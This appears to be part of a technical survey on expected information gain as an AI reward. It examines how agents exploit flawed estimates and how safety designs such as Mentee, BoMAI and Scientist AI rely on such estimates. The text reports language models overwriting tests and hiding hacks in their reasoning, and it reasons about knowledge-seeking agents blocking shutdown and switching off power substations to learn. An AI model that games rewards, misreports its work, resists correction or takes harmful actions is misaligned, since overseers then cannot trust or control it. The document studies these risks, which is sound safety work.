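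With exact beliefs, total information gain is also a good measure of exploration. Viteri and colleagues consider a finite list of possible worlds, each with a prior probability. They define one exploration strategy as better than another if the evidence it collects could be used to simulate the other's evidence, but not the reverse. They prove that the better strategy always has a higher undiscounted total information gain.

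The limit on the total assumes that the agent's own model generates the results. If the model is wrong, an agent that applies Bayes' rule exactly can still swing endlessly between beliefs, which it does not expect to do. For example, the source behind question B secretly flips a coin, while the agent believes it is right 90% of the time. The "yes" and "no" answers keep cancelling out, so the agent repeatedly returns to even odds. By a standard calculation for random walks, its divergences add up to about 125 bits on average over 10,000 flips, although it had only one bit to learn. The reward per flip shrinks over time, but the total grows without limit. The agent's net drop in entropy is still at most one bit.

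Researchers can also check records of beliefs for movement that exceeds the reduction in uncertainty. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that the two are equal in expectation for a Bayesian, when movement is the squared change in probability and uncertainty is p(1 − p). *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty match in this way when both come from the same decision problem. Squared change matches p(1 − p) because both come from forecasting under squared error, and KL divergence matches entropy. If a reward mixes measures from different problems, the equality no longer holds, even for a perfect Bayesian.

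Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Beliefs inferred from a large sports-betting market moved about as much as they should, once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. One likely cause of excess movement is giving too little weight to earlier evidence, which has the same effect as forgetting it. The forecasters had no incentive to exaggerate their belief changes, but a reward for movement would still have been too high. An agent trained on such a reward would also have an incentive to increase the excess.

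### Bonuses that cannot be hacked

Many agents receive information gain as a bonus added to their task reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) prove in *BAMDP Shaping* which bonuses can be added safely. They treat learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a decision problem whose state includes the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. The best strategy in this problem explores only as much as is worthwhile for the task.

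Take any function φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each history h of observations. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus is certain to leave the best strategy unchanged in every such problem if and only if it has the form

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. In the sum of the agent's discounted bonuses, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential remains, and the agent cannot change it. For any bonus without this form, Lidayan and colleagues construct a problem in which the bonus changes the best strategy.

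If the potential φ is the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the bonus is the drop in entropy. With discounting, the correct bonus is the old entropy minus γ times the new entropy. The potential can be any function of the history, so this protection does not require accurate beliefs.

A bonus that cannot change the best strategy also gives the agent no lasting reason to learn. With discounting, its total is the same whatever the agent does, so an agent with no other reward would be indifferent between question A and the coin. The bonus can still help an agent find a good strategy sooner. Without discounting, the last potential does not shrink to zero, so the agent keeps a reason to end up certain. It might give up some task reward for that certainty, but for the eight hypotheses never more than 3 bits' worth.

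The theorem applies when training searches over whole learning strategies. Reinforcement learning more often searches for one fixed policy while the bonus changes as data accumulate. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest total reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best policy for the task, provided that the potential never decreases and has an upper limit. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, so no policy can then earn much from the bonus. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, and the paper describes a correction for episodes of different lengths.

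Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the bonuses that naturally meet these conditions, but neither measure of realised gain does so without a change. Certainty falls when an answer contradicts earlier ones, and the running total of divergences has no upper limit. The highest certainty reached so far meets both conditions because it never falls and has an upper limit. The agent with the swinging belief would earn 0.531 bits from it only once.

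In one of their experiments, a machine had 100 levers, of which one paid out. A bonus for pulling varied levers, which lacks the right form, kept the agent switching between the paying lever and others. This earned the agent more total reward, including the bonus, than always pulling the paying lever would have, but less real reward. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried so far made the agent explore more and still let it settle on the paying lever.

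On the Mountain Car task, a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. A bonus for the greatest distance reached so far helped it reach the goal sooner. None of these bonuses estimated EIG, but the reward for varied pulls has the same flaw as the reward for swinging beliefs, because the agent can indefinitely produce what each one rewards.

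### Evidence that agents exploit flawed rewards

In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area collecting the same items instead of finishing the race. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this case and warns that every extra reward term gives a policy another target to exploit. A bonus for information gain is one such term. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that stronger training makes the problem worse because it pushes an agent towards unusual behaviour. A substitute measure tends to agree with the real goal on ordinary behaviour but not on unusual behaviour.

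Recent studies report many examples in language models. According to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained on coding tasks have overwritten tests, altered scoring functions and ended programs early to get a passing score. The paper also describes a subtler case, in which models given reasoning tasks produce outputs that satisfy an automatic checker without doing the intended reasoning.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) studies research agents that call search engines and other tools. These agents influence the sources later used to calculate their reward, which makes them similar to agents that maximise information gain. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a model submitted code containing a hack, but in its written reasoning it omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate. The model recognised the technique as a hack but excused it when judging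 its own work.

Results from a controlled test are more mixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid worlds so that language models can play them as text. In several of these, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In a test where a supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. All four models tested took a forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

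In a version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, one of which gave a reward. It averaged only 9.4 on the visible reward, against 24.1 for a larger model that completed laps, so the behavior was a poor strategy even by that measure, although it resembles the belief-swing loop. The prompt also did not say what the task was. When the researchers told another model that had also done badly to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Some of these failures are therefore better described as getting stuck than as exploiting a reward.

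Çağatan and Zhao then trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. This raised the visible reward but not the hidden score. The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward, before they had tried the safer one. Neither using larger models nor changing the prompt fixed this. The result suggests that more training on a flawed EIG estimate would not by itself correct the flaw, although the study did not test such estimates.

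### Demonstrations with estimates of information gain

Few experiments directly demonstrate this incentive with EIG estimates, and they are small. The clearest example already described is the failure of the learned marginal in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, although they did not confirm that the policy was exploiting the marginal's errors. Another is the rise in generic questions when Kong and colleagues removed the gate on their information reward. The noisy-TV experiments mostly concern prediction error rather than EIG estimates.

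*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) describes an agent that kept receiving reward for information after its task had failed. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered questions by reading documents one at a time. Its reward for each document was the increase in the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gave to the correct answer. Because the copy was frozen, the agent could raise its reward only by choosing what the copy read, not by changing the copy's beliefs through training.

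| Outcome of the attempt | Average information reward (nats) | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct answer | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Invalid format | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Attempts in an invalid format got no credit for their answers and a penalty for their format, but they earned more for information than valid wrong answers because they took more turns. Per turn, the invalid attempts earned about 1.5 nats and the valid wrong ones about 1.6.

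Malformed outputs fell from 59% before training to 4% after 100 training steps, then rose to 12% after 200, while the weight on information gain was increasing. The rise could mean that the agent was beginning to neglect the task, but this was a single training run, and the reward based on token overlap with the right answer kept improving. A run without the information reward did far worse, and by the end all its outputs were malformed.

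None of these experiments shows an agent that learned to swing its beliefs, or to make its posterior overconfident, to get more reward. The calculations above show that this behaviour would increase some rewards, but the experiments do not establish whether ordinary training would lead to it. They mostly used small models, short tasks or rewards tied to a known answer, which leaves an agent little room to discover such a strategy.

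### Whether the errors only waste effort

Arguably, none of this is dangerous. An agent that flips a coin forever is useless but harmless, and its developers will notice that it has learned nothing and fix the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, largely agree. They write that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically change the objective to fix a problem once they find it. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing serious harm takes competence. The belief-swing loop seems even less threatening, because an agent that can raise its score by changing its own beliefs needs nothing from the rest of the world.

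The waste can be large even when the agent computes information gain accurately. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies agents that add an information bonus to a task reward that stays the same across episodes. To explore for long enough, an agent needs a bonus at least as large as the amount by which it may be underestimating an action's value. After N tries, that amount shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N. After 10,000 tries, the two factors are 0.01 and 0.0001. The bonus therefore becomes too small too early, and the agent has a fixed chance of giving up on the best action, after which its losses grow in proportion to time. But when the task reward changes, accurate information gain can be an advantage.

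Wasted effort can also be hard to notice, because the reward a developer monitors is the estimated information gain, which stays high while the agent exploits an error. An agent that swings its beliefs back and forth will even appear to be weighing evidence, since it reaches confident conclusions and often changes its mind. Developers can fix the reward only if they have a separate measure of what the agent has learned.

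The more serious reply concerns more capable agents. Marklund and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They define a catastrophe as a result much worse than the designer would have had without a competent agent. To avoid one, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. In their example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its code.

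Their proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and optimises perfectly, which no current agent does. They also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful.

The same reasoning applies to an agent whose goal is estimated information gain. If each coin flip earns it 0.6 bits, a capable agent has a reason to acquire more coins and to stop anyone from taking them away. An agent that earns reward by shifting its beliefs back and forth needs few coins, but it still has a reason to keep its computer running and its reward function unchanged.

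Rewarding an agent for reducing its entropy about a fixed unknown weakens this incentive, because the total gain is limited, but does not remove it. An agent that has gained 2.99 of 3 possible bits still prefers any action that adds another 0.001 bits, regardless of its other effects, unless the agent's objective also counts them.

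## Safety proposals that rely on expected information gain

Some proposals for safer AI make EIG the agent's only goal. Others use it to decide when an agent should hand control to a person, how long it should stay cautious, or which experiments it should suggest. Overestimating EIG is most harmful when it is the agent's only goal. When EIG determines how often the agent consults a person, underestimating it is worse, because the agent stops asking too soon.

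### Agents that seek only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher or rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The design builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-seeking agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run either agent, so the results below describe ideal agents with exact beliefs.

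Orseau's agent gives a prior weight to every possible deterministic world. It chooses actions whose results should rule out as much of this weight as possible. Ruling out half of the remaining weight gains one bit, as question A does.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what such an agent would do with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box, which applies that program to the observation from the world before the agent receives it. The box represents any shortcut a capable agent might use to control its own inputs. They compared four ideal agents.

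| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Observed reward | Shows itself the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
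| Knowledge-seeking | Weight of the possible worlds ruled out | Does not use it consistently, and goes on exploring |

The reward-seeking agent starts using the box, at the latest, when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it would earn without the box and the highest possible reward is 1. If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will have started by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

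In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that a knowledge-seeking agent cannot fake knowledge the way an agent can fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. In the running example, a box that answers "yes" to every question leaves all eight hypotheses at 1/8, so the information gain is zero.

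Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes the agent already knows how its environment works, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

The explanation also assumes that the agent remembers what it did. Orseau told Muehlhauser that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, the agent will generally find it hard to notice. An agent rewarded for the divergence at each step could then gain reward by forgetting, just as it could from a belief that swings back and forth. Ring and Orseau's agent avoids this because its score depends only on how much it will know at one distant time, and forgetting lowers that score.

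### Noise and the 2013 agent

The 2011 agent has a serious flaw, which Orseau acknowledged in the interview. It works only in deterministic worlds, and elsewhere it can count noise as information. Every flip of question C's coin rules out half of the deterministic worlds that had predicted all the flips so far, so the agent counts one bit of information gained per flip, forever. Orseau compared this to staring endlessly at a television that is not tuned to a channel, and granted that people could reasonably call it self-delusion.

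*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed the flaw with an agent called KL-KSA. Its hypotheses include worlds with randomness, and it maximises the exact EIG, which subtracts the noise. The paper shows that the agent does not count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it does not take.

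Leike and Hutter point out that both kinds of agent eventually act as well as possible in deterministic worlds, so the difference appears only when there is noise. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, demonstrated this difference in a grid world by placing a tile that shows random observations next to an agent's starting position. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations stayed to watch the tile, while KL-KSA explored the grid normally.

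### What an exact knowledge-seeker would still do

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They show that such an agent would not deceive itself, but not that it would be safe for others.

Suppose the eight hypotheses are about which of eight substations would black out a city if it failed. The agent can ask an engineer, who is wrong 10% of the time, whether the critical one is among the first four. This is question B, which gives 0.531 bits. Switching off the first four substations gives 1 bit, so an agent that maximises exact EIG prefers to switch them off, despite the risk of a blackout.

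The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau extended their model so that the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent does not go that far, because survival has no value to it unless it also learns. But it must still prevent the environment from changing its code so that it can keep choosing good experiments, and that environment includes people who want to correct it or switch it off.

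If the agent maximises an estimate of EIG, the delusion box can become useful to it again. Suppose the agent programs the box to show a fixed word, and its learned marginal gives that word a probability of 1/1,000. Every hypothesis predicts the word with certainty, so the true EIG is zero, but the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The agent can receive this reward at every step until training corrects the marginal. An estimate that scores a learned posterior against the true hypothesis would average zero or less here, so it would give the agent no reason to use the box.

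### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It avoids them because a trapped agent has nothing more to learn. But this protection weakens as the agent's knowledge grows. Suppose the agent has safely learned 2 of the 3 bits it can learn, and asking the only source of the last bit destroys the agent 99 times out of 100 before it gets an answer. The EIG of asking is 0.01 bits and every safe action has an EIG of zero, so the agent asks.

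Whether something is a trap in this sense also depends only on how it affects the agent. The blackout in the substation example can kill people, which is irreversible, but it is not a trap in this sense because the agent can go on learning.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result about exploration in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. In a dangerous world, such an agent will, with probability 1, be destroyed or lose any opportunity to be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act.

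The proof has two steps.

1. The agent must try everything, again and again. If it gave up on some plan, there would be a computable world, identical to the real one so far, in which one more attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that performs well in every computable world cannot ignore this one.
2. If opportunities for disaster keep recurring, and some plan causes it with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

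The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Two of the agents it covers explore by maximising exact EIG. BayesExp explores whenever the EIG exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and Inq explores with a probability that rises with the EIG. The theorem is slightly weaker for agents that, like BayesExp, are optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues note that both agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even if the assumption about reward is false.

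The theorem does not specify when the disaster happens, and it applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable world in advance. An agent that explores less thoroughly may avoid the disaster. AIXI, which values information only for the reward it might bring, can stop exploring. In one example, an agent can collect a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that may never give a reward. After it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward is 102/103. The expected value of another attempt is then less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again. An agent that maximises EIG would still have something to learn from the action, and would not count the lost reward against trying it.

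### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a human or an existing system that people trust. Mentee has beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. Most of the time it picks the actions with the highest expected reward under these beliefs. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching:

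$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{1}{m(m+1)}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k<m}\min\left(\frac{\eta V_{m,k}}{m},\,1\right)\right]$$

V_{m,k} is the EIG, calculated k steps ago, of letting the mentor act for m steps, and η sets how readily the agent asks. The weights add up to 1, so β is a probability. Including recent values keeps β up for all m steps, which gives the mentor a chance to finish something that is informative only when complete.

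If the values are exact, the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses, and the agent's planning horizon is bounded, then the probability of handing over control falls to zero and the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting large information gains forever. Once it expects to learn nothing from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, and it would do so if that were better.

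Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps that give a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent, all three of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps.

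Even when expected information gain is computed exactly, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee may generalise badly from what it has seen and end up in a disaster while pursuing reward. The mentor also has to be trustworthy, since the agent learns about the world from what the mentor chooses to do.

### BoMAI and the direction of error

An earlier design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), uses a simpler version of the same rule. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, place the agent's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. Changing the outside world therefore cannot help it earn reward in time. At the start of each episode, a human mentor takes over with probability

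$$p=\min\{1,\eta\cdot\mathrm{EIG}\}$$

Here the EIG is what the agent expects to learn about the world and the mentor from an episode under the mentor's control. It is used so that the agent learns enough to perform at least as well as the mentor. The sealed room and the short horizon are meant to keep the agent from seeking power. The safety result holds only in the limit and under further assumptions.

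In both designs, overestimating the information gain wastes the mentor's time, while underestimating it leaves the agent acting on beliefs it should have checked. Learned lower bounds, which protect an information-seeking agent, are therefore the riskier choice here. If η is 0.1 per bit, as in the Mentee experiment, and an episode under the mentor would give 12 bits, the exact rule always calls the mentor. A contrastive bound with 15 contrast samples cannot exceed 4 bits, so an agent using it would call the mentor at most 40% of the time. An agent using an ensemble whose members have come to agree would hardly ever call.

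Neither agent, as defined, has a reason to distort the estimate, because Mentee plans as if it would choose every later action itself and BoMAI ignores later episodes. But training a practical version on the rewards it actually receives could favour beliefs that produce a low EIG, because they lead to fewer interruptions by the mentor. In the grid experiment, for example, the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a reward dispenser, and Mentee was slow to return.

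Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of p² over all of BoMAI's episodes is a finite number S, where p is the probability that the mentor leads an episode. On average, the mentor therefore leads at most √(nS) of the first n episodes. With S = 25, this is at most 500 of the first 10,000 episodes and 5,000 of the first million. S can be very large, though. A standard argument shows that S is at most η times the prior entropy, divided by the prior probability of the true world and mentor. With η = 0.1, 3 bits of entropy and a prior probability of 1/8, this limit is 2.4, but an agent that considers every computable world may give the true one a tiny probability, which makes the limit much larger.

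### Uncertainty about goals

Another safety idea is to make an agent uncertain about what people want, in the hope that it will act cautiously and accept correction until it knows. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum from about 2019, Michael Cohen argues that uncertainty is not enough, because the agent has a reason to be careful only while it expects to learn more. If it expects no future observation to change its beliefs about its goal, it maximises the average over the possible goals, however uncertain it is.

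Suppose a household robot does not know whether its owner wants some old papers thrown away. Throwing them out has a reward of +10 if the owner wants them gone and −8 if not, and leaving them has a reward of 0. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the robot has one bit of uncertainty. If it can never reach the owner, it throws the papers out, because the expected reward is +1. If it can ask the owner and asking reduces the reward by 1, it asks, because the expected reward is then 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

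Positive EIG is necessary for this kind of caution but does not guarantee it. If throwing the papers out were worth either +10 or +2, asking would still give the robot a full bit about the owner's wishes, but the robot would act at once because the answer could not change its decision.

Even an agent that computes the EIG exactly eventually loses its caution because, as Cohen notes, the EIG of its own course of action tends to zero. This can happen while the agent is still uncertain about situations it never enters, so a robot that has stopped learning may still be wrong about what its owner would want in an emergency. Underestimating the EIG makes the agent lose its caution sooner, while overestimating it makes the agent ask questions from which it learns nothing.

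The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he talks about uncertainty because designers change it in the code, and agreed that uncertainty matters only while the agent can still learn. Wei Dai, another commenter, linked to earlier attempts to build safety on uncertain goals, which had not seemed promising. One of them concerns "updated deference", the worry that an agent no longer has a reason to let people correct it once it has learned all it can about its goal.

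Shah does not find that worry compelling. He would accept an agent that prevented people from shutting it down if it had ended up with the right goal. He objects instead that designers may fail to include the true goal among the candidates, and that they have to choose how probable each observation is under each goal, which no fact about the world settles. An agent with the wrong probabilities can compute its EIG exactly and still become certain of the wrong goal, much like the agent that never considered the faulty cable.

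Cohen thought the problem of interpreting observations might be solvable, but he added that the agent must be unable to manipulate the probabilities and must understand the true goal well by the time it stops learning. At first he suggested that the evidence might have to identify the best policy. Shah thought this was too strong, since a robot that cleans a house fairly regularly does not need the perfect schedule.

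### How fast the expected gain falls

Cohen wrote that the EIG falls to zero "pretty fast". When Shah pointed out that the theorem Cohen cited gives no rate, Cohen replied that the sum of the EIG over all time steps should be finite. He inferred that the EIG at step t falls faster than 1/t.

A finite sum does not imply that EIG falls as fast as 1/t. Suppose the world contains an endless series of unrelated yes-or-no facts. The k-th fact carries 1/k² bits of uncertainty, and the agent sees it at step 2ᵏ and learns nothing at other steps. The total is finite, about 1.64 bits. At step 1,048,576 the agent sees the twentieth fact, and its EIG is 0.0025 bits, more than 2,600 times 1/t. This ratio grows without limit as k increases.

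The inference would be valid if the EIG never rose, but it can rise. After one "yes" to question B, asking again has an EIG of 0.211 bits, and a "no" then raises it back to 0.531 bits. The paper on BoMAI makes a similar inference in saying that a finite sum of p² essentially means that p falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. The same series of facts is a counterexample if the kth fact is visible only when the mentor leads episode 2ᵏ.

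Whether the total EIG is finite depends on the prior. Cohen, Catt and Hutter find that for an unknown success rate with a uniform prior, the EIG of the next trial falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trials so far. The gains add up to about 9.4 bits after a million trials and 14.3 after a billion, and they grow without limit. The agents in their paper avoid this because they consider a countable list of possible worlds with a finite-entropy prior.

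A finite total EIG limits how often the EIG can be large. If the agent expects to gain 3 bits in all, it expects at most 300 steps with an EIG above 0.01 bits. Those steps may come at any time, so an agent can stop being cautious long before it has seen the rare event that would correct its beliefs.

### Scientist AI as a source of experiments

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model produces theories, weighted by how probable they are given the data, and a neural network called the inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. The system uses EIG to help scientists choose experiments. People run the experiments and add the results to the data.

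There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues propose training two more networks. One estimates the EIG of an experiment from its description. Producing each of its training examples takes three steps.

1. An early version of the experiment generator, set to explore widely, proposes an experiment.
2. The world model supplies a relevant theory, drawn according to its probability.
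3. The system simulates a result, assuming that the theory is true.

The training target is the logarithm of the ratio in the EIG formula. For question B, the target is 0.848 bits when the simulated answer is right and −2.322 bits when it is wrong. A network trained on squared error learns the average target, 0.531 bits, which is the correct EIG. For the coin flip, every target is zero. However, the system's neural networks supply both probabilities in the ratio, so their errors can make the estimate too high or too low. Training uses only simulated results, so it cannot reveal that the theories are wrong.

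The other network, the experiment generator, is trained to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is higher. Bengio and colleagues would use a GFlowNet, a method for training a network to sample options in proportion to a score instead of always choosing the best.

The table shows the average bits of information per experiment from sampling and from maximising when only questions B, C and F are available. In the second row, a flawed estimator scores the coin at 0.737 bits. In the last row, there are 1,000 different coins, and the estimator scores each at 0.01 bits.

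| Estimates | Maximise | Sample in proportion to the estimate | Sample in proportion to its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exact | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| One large overestimate | 0 | 0.294 | 0.248 |
| 1,000 small overestimates | 0.531 | 0.047 | 0.427 |

Sampling loses little when the estimates are right, and it limits the damage from a single large error. It does badly when many worthless experiments each have a slightly positive estimate, because together they receive most of the probability. Squaring the estimates before sampling reduces this problem but removes some of the protection against large errors. Bengio and colleagues mention that a similar adjustment, a change of "temperature", can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate maximiser, so the protection depends on how the designer sets the temperature.

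### Tampering, missing theories and dangerous experiments

Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that designs experiments might try to tamper with the sources of information gain. They propose describing each experiment as taking place in a hypothetical world where the AI's own computations lie outside the experiment, so that plans to alter its code would not enter the calculation. They also give the system no memory between queries, which makes it harder to pursue a scheme over many experiments.

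This addresses deliberate tampering but leaves ordinary estimation errors. The estimator can overrate a legitimate coin experiment that tampers with no code, and training will draw the generator towards that experiment. As one safeguard, the estimator trains on examples from an exploratory version of the generator, which gives it more training on the kinds of experiments the generator favours. The hypothetical world can also cause errors. If its description contradicts the system's data, it has a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Bengio and colleagues advise rejecting such queries.

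Underestimates come mainly from missing theories. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of finding every peak without visiting every spot. An experiment that would expose a missing theory has an EIG near zero if all the known theories predict the same result, as with question E when nobody has thought of the cable. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would include the cable if an engineer had once suspected it, but not an explanation that nobody has considered.

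Switching off the substations would still maximize exact EIG. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Scientist AI to act as a guardrail too, blocking any experiment whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. This should work in the substation example, because the theories predict a 50% chance of a blackout. The guardrail is less reliable when the danger comes from something the world model has missed, since it relies on the same theories as the information-gain estimate. The whole plan is a research proposal, and Bengio and colleagues report no tests of it.

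### Later versions without a drive to experiment

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Bengio's colleagues at LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, gives information gain a smaller role. It describes a system that neither performs experiments nor seeks understanding beyond what it can infer from past data. If two theories fit all the observations equally well, the system averages over them and does not look for an experiment that would separate them. In the running example, it would keep giving each of the eight hypotheses a probability of 1/8 until someone else chose to ask question A.

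*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition on training. The Predictor, the part of the system that gives probabilities, learns from a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions. It therefore gets no reward in the current training run for influencing which data people collect next. If people later observe those effects, they may add the observations only to the dataset for a new run.

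The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a Predictor that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the trained Predictor has at most a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not push the Predictor towards them. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite but does not give its value.

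The guarantee covers only the Predictor, not agents built on it. It also excludes errors caused by too little data and datasets engineered to steer the Predictor's conclusions. An experiment generator like the 2025 one would be built on the Predictor, so its errors would need separate checks. It would also influence the data for the next training run. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment, because that would reward a version for making the world easier to predict. Choosing between experiment generators by the next Predictor's accuracy would create a similar incentive, since a generator could do well by proposing only experiments with easily predicted results.

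## Testing an estimate and limiting what an agent can gain from its errors

A developer can test an estimator of expected information gain before letting an agent maximise it, and can limit what the agent gains from any error the tests miss. Of the five checks below, the first two test only the estimator, and the other three also test what the agent does with it.

### 1. Compare with exact values on small problems

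The developer first runs the estimator on problems with known answers, such as questions A, B, C and F or a linear-Gaussian model. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares programs that find documents for language models, did this for an estimator built from decision trees. On five synthetic problems with true values between 0.06 and 1.12, the estimates were all too low, by 2% to 7%. These results give little evidence of how accurate the estimator would be for designs with an expected information gain of 10 bits.

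When exact values are unavailable, an estimate can be checked against known limits. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) checked estimators of the monetary value of medical research. The estimated value of a trial rose with its size, from about £97 for 20 patients towards £329, the value of knowing the treatment's effect exactly. In the running example, the expected information gain from repeated answers to question B must approach 1 bit and never exceed it, because a perfect answer gives 1 bit.

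This check catches programming mistakes and large biases, but it misses errors that appear only at full scale. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) audited estimators of how much a protein model's internal representation reveals about the effects of mutations. Three estimators had passed a test with known answers at the size of one model. The audit then tested them on synthetic data with about 7,400 training examples and 4,096 or 5,120 numbers per example, matching the sizes of two larger representations. All three recovered too little information, although they ranked the signals correctly and repeated runs agreed. A network given the signal's location recovered 93% to 99% of the strongest signal, so the data did contain the missing information. Test problems should therefore match the real one in size and number of samples, and agreement between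 runs is not evidence of accuracy.

### 2. Bracket the value between two bounds

Next, the developer computes lower and upper bounds on the expected information gain of the agent's chosen design and the main alternatives. With ten samples, the contrastive lower bound and nested Monte Carlo place question B between 0.483 and 0.582 bits and question F between 0.412 and 0.597, so the ranking is unclear. With 100 samples, B's gain is at least 0.526 bits and F's is at most 0.490, so B is better. Both bounds for the coin are exactly zero.

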